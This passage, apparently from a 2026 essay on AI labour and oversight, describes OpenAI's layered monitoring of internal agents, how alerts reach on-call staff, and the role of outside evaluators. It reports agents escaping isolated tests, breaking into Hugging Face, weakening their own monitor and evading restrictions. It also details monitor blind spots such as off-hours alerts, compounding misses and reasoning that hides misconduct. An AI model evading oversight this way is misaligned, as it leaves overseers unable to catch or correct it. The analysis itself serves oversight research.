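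These people may be less free to object than they appear. Many employees at AI companies own shares in them. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, so even a 0.001% holding would have been worth $1.8 million on paper. A machinist at GE's Lynn plant had no such reason to be relaxed about losing his job. Shares could make employees sincerely less worried about automation, or keep them quiet about their worries. None of the published surveys compares people's views with their holdings, so we can only guess at the effect of equity.

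Belief in the company's mission could work in a similar way. Someone who thinks that careful people ought to build powerful AI first may accept losing satisfying work as a reasonable sacrifice. The same belief can make complaining about their own job feel selfish, so they might talk about the risk to humanity instead. As with the pilots, that wouldn't make the safety argument insincere or wrong.

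Employees may also be afraid of looking slow. When colleagues say they produce four times as much with Claude, someone who prefers to work by hand will stand out, even though Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Almog's freelancers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see it, apparently because they feared it would make them look less capable. At a company that makes AI, employees probably feel the opposite pressure, and those answering a survey under their own names may have overstated how much they use and like Claude.

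The transcripts show, independently of the survey, that staff were giving Claude longer and harder tasks, but they can't show whether anyone felt able to refuse. In 2025 an engineer who disliked Claude's work could usually take the task back. That gets harder once colleagues expect several times as much output, and harder still if the engineer has gone months without writing any code.

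## Automated monitors of AI agents and the staff who answer them

An engineer who gives an agent a task can look at the result, but the agents across a whole AI company now do far more than anyone could read. So OpenAI has other AI models read what its agents do and alert a person when something looks wrong. The staff who answer these alerts have a monitoring job in which software does almost all of the watching.

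### Why nobody can read it all

By March 2026 OpenAI had been using software to monitor its internal coding agents for five months. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that the software had analysed tens of millions of sessions in that time. If there were 20 million sessions and a person could check one in five minutes, reading them all would have taken about 1.7 million hours, or five months of full-time work for roughly 1,900 people. The software flagged about 1,000 sessions for human review, or about seven a day. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and none of the flagged sessions reached the highest level of severity.

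According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, the amount of code written at Anthropic is still rising exponentially, and the company has built its own replacement for GitHub, the service where most programmers store and review code, to handle the volume.

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a serious limit of OpenAI's early system, which reviewed sessions only after they ended. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also discusses delayed review of internal use. A delayed review can show what an agent did and perhaps help prevent a repeat, but it can't stop the agent.

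In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during those tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had observed an agent getting disallowed internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Better software would still have needed people to act on what it found.

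### From a signal to a person

OpenAI then expanded the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system's purpose as letting responders intervene before an incident escalates. The system runs checks that use fewer resources before those that use more.

The cheapest monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even though this produces false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, because it is still finding out whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* notes that OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the next stage without using the probes.

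There, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full history. One version looks for incidents that need someone to step in, and another for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

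A rough calculation shows why OpenAI needs several stages. Twenty million sessions in five months is about 133,000 a day. If a reviewing model wrongly flagged only one in 1,000, people would get 133 false alarms a day. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take 44 hours. If an investigating agent first dismissed 95% of these false alarms, people would have about seven a day left to check.

But the investigating agent may also dismiss some real incidents. A case normally has to get through every stage before a person sees it, so if three stages each forward 95% of the real incidents they receive, only about 86% will reach a person. This differs from the layers of protection engineers often praise, where one layer can stop what another misses. OpenAI has not published its detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many real incidents are missed. Outsiders couldn't check Meta's claim that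 its automated reviews were more accurate, for the same reason.

OpenAI says that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other models, Terra and Luna. It concedes that part of the difference came from tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol.

Much like Bainbridge's plant operator, the responder is called in by an alarm with no feel for what the process has been doing. The investigating agent helps by supplying a history of the case, but the responder then relies on one model's account of what another model did, with little time to check it. A responder who gets used to accurate accounts could easily fall into automation bias. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and the same material could give responders regular practice at finding mistakes in the accounts.

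### Eighteen minutes in September

In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

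This was a good response, and faster than the target OpenAI had set in August, which was for safety teams to receive alerts within 30 minutes, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. But it is a single case that OpenAI chose to publicize.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitors.

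The result also depends on the assumption that someone would have answered. Diario TI reports that OpenAI can't keep notifications on around the clock for everything because of false alarms. Only alerts from its most advanced training can wake someone at any hour. OpenAI switches off alerts for internal Codex use and limits the rest to working hours.

Working hours cover about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An alert raised at five on a Friday afternoon might wait 64 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is more than twice the warning time in OpenAI's replay. The July incident began in evaluations rather than in training, so it might have fallen under the working-hours rule.

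The September incident shows the value of round-the-clock cover. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, a Sunday.

False alarms often lead to disuse, and here the company itself has reduced the notifications. That may be sensible, but it also means that the software's accuracy determines how much human oversight the company can maintain.

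OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody cleared a critical alert within 30 minutes. Like the F-16's collision avoidance system, it would act when the person didn't. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, since one unanswered alert on a Friday evening could stop the work for a whole weekend. That would tempt managers to make the monitors less sensitive, or staff to clear alerts too quickly.

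The pause would not help if the person on call misjudged the alert. Someone woken at three in the morning could be groggy for the whole half hour, like a resting pilot called back to the controls, and might clear a real alert to go back to bed.

### Which judgements stay with people

People at OpenAI still investigate serious alerts and decide what to do about them. They also decide whether a model may move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each step requires a safety review. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In November the company announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page introduces as a way "to track and stop AI workloads".

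According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, rules from September 2026 let any employee report misaligned behaviour and ask the company to disclose it publicly, though technical staff make the decision.

Outside the company, software has more of the authority. A version of the system monitors customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity when those models use tools. It can pause a conversation and doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

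Even inside OpenAI, staff still make the final decisions but have given up much of the work of finding cases to review, so they mostly judge what the software has selected. They also test the safeguards by having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape from their isolated environments.

OpenAI has been more careful about letting its monitors affect training. A model that earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of avoiding it, as happened in earlier research that OpenAI cites. So when the monitors flag something during training, the company does not change the reward or remove the example. Airlines reached a similar arrangement with their pilots for a similar reason, but the pilots could bargain for their terms and hold the airline to them, while OpenAI can change its training policy at any time.

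This restraint may not be enough to keep the reasoning readable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of the company's three ways to measure alignment, so reasoning that is harder to monitor would also weaken the evidence that a model is safe to release. The Astra result supports Verma's argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

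### What the staff think of it

There is very little direct evidence of how OpenAI's staff feel about this work. The company hasn't published a survey like Anthropic's, and no one who answers the alerts appears to have described the job publicly.

In July 2026, OpenAI took an internal model offline because it kept getting around restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an employee who posts as roon and who welcomed the decision to withdraw "a well loved system" despite the disruption to the company's own work. The comment suggests that staff had liked using the model, and that at least one of them accepted losing it for the sake of safety. It isn't evidence of how people felt if their own project stopped.

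Mowshowitz was less reassured. He praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and accepted monitoring as an additional protection, but not as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to escape. He thought that if the company only patched each incident, it would eventually face a disaster. In August Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, also told reporters that the safeguards were "by no means sufficient", because the models were improving so quickly.

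The complaint on record about false alarms comes from the company itself, which gave it as the reason for limiting notifications. Individual responders may well be annoyed by false alarms, but none seems to have said so publicly. Nobody appears to have complained publicly about slow responses from on-call staff either.

The lack of discussion about privacy is more surprising. OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, and the earlier version of the system checked whether an agent's behaviour matched what its user wanted. To judge that, the software has to read the employee's instructions, so a system built to monitor agents also monitors the people who use them, much as a flight recorder does with pilots. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of the airlines' non-punitive agreements.

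Employees might not mind the monitoring, since they already work on company computers and many of them worry about what agents could do. They might also be reluctant to complain. Mowshowitz noted in October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without giving the public a good explanation. Nothing links those dismissals to monitoring, but they could make other people more cautious about criticizing the company. There is too little evidence to treat the lack of complaints as consent.

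### Outsiders inside the company

Staff who build and operate a monitoring system are poorly placed to judge it, because they share its designers' assumptions and their employer wants to keep training its models. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company with access to its code, documents and staff.

Two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's AI monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of its expansion.

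The reviewers found several gaps in the monitoring, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* later reported that agents had weakened it in two coding tasks. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported that the reviewers estimated the system could cover between 75% and 94% of the relevant activity by agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The share that escaped could therefore have been from 6% to 25%, and even people with deep access couldn't narrow that range.

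OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. AI companies worry that evaluators might take their secrets to rivals. The FAA gave much the same reason in 1980 for keeping ALPA out of the certification of the DC-9-80. The concern is legitimate, but the public cannot tell whether a removed passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company.

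The evaluators also could not confirm that OpenAI had repaired the flaws. In its original notice, METR took OpenAI's word that all of them had been fixed. It corrected the notice on 29 October because one repair was still under way. The error was small, but it shows why evaluators should check repairs themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and critics objected to the commercial ties between the two companies. The objection is reasonable, because a firm that profits from a company's products has a reason to go easy on it. Financial auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them. However, Accenture could supply far more people than the two researchers who examined OpenAI, although more people would help only if they knew what to look for.

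In Abbott's terms, staff, models and outsiders each hold part of the jurisdiction over judging these systems. Models select the cases that need attention, and staff decide whether to intervene. Executives and a board committee make the final decision on whether a model goes ahead. Outsiders have the weakest claim because they see only what the company lets them see.

Some people want outsiders to have much more power. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) called this a company "grading its own homework" and argued that no AI developer should decide for itself whether a model is safe to release. METR and Redwood faced the same obstacle to testing six months later.

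The strongest argument for leaving the decision with staff is that they know the systems best and can act within minutes, which no outside body could have done in September. That is a good reason to let them answer the alerts, but a much weaker one for letting their employer decide whether the monitoring is good enough, because someone else can usually take a few weeks to check that. Independent evaluators would need the right to retest repairs and to publish their conclusions without the company's permission. Even then, they would have less power than an aviation regulator, which can refuse to certify an aircraft.
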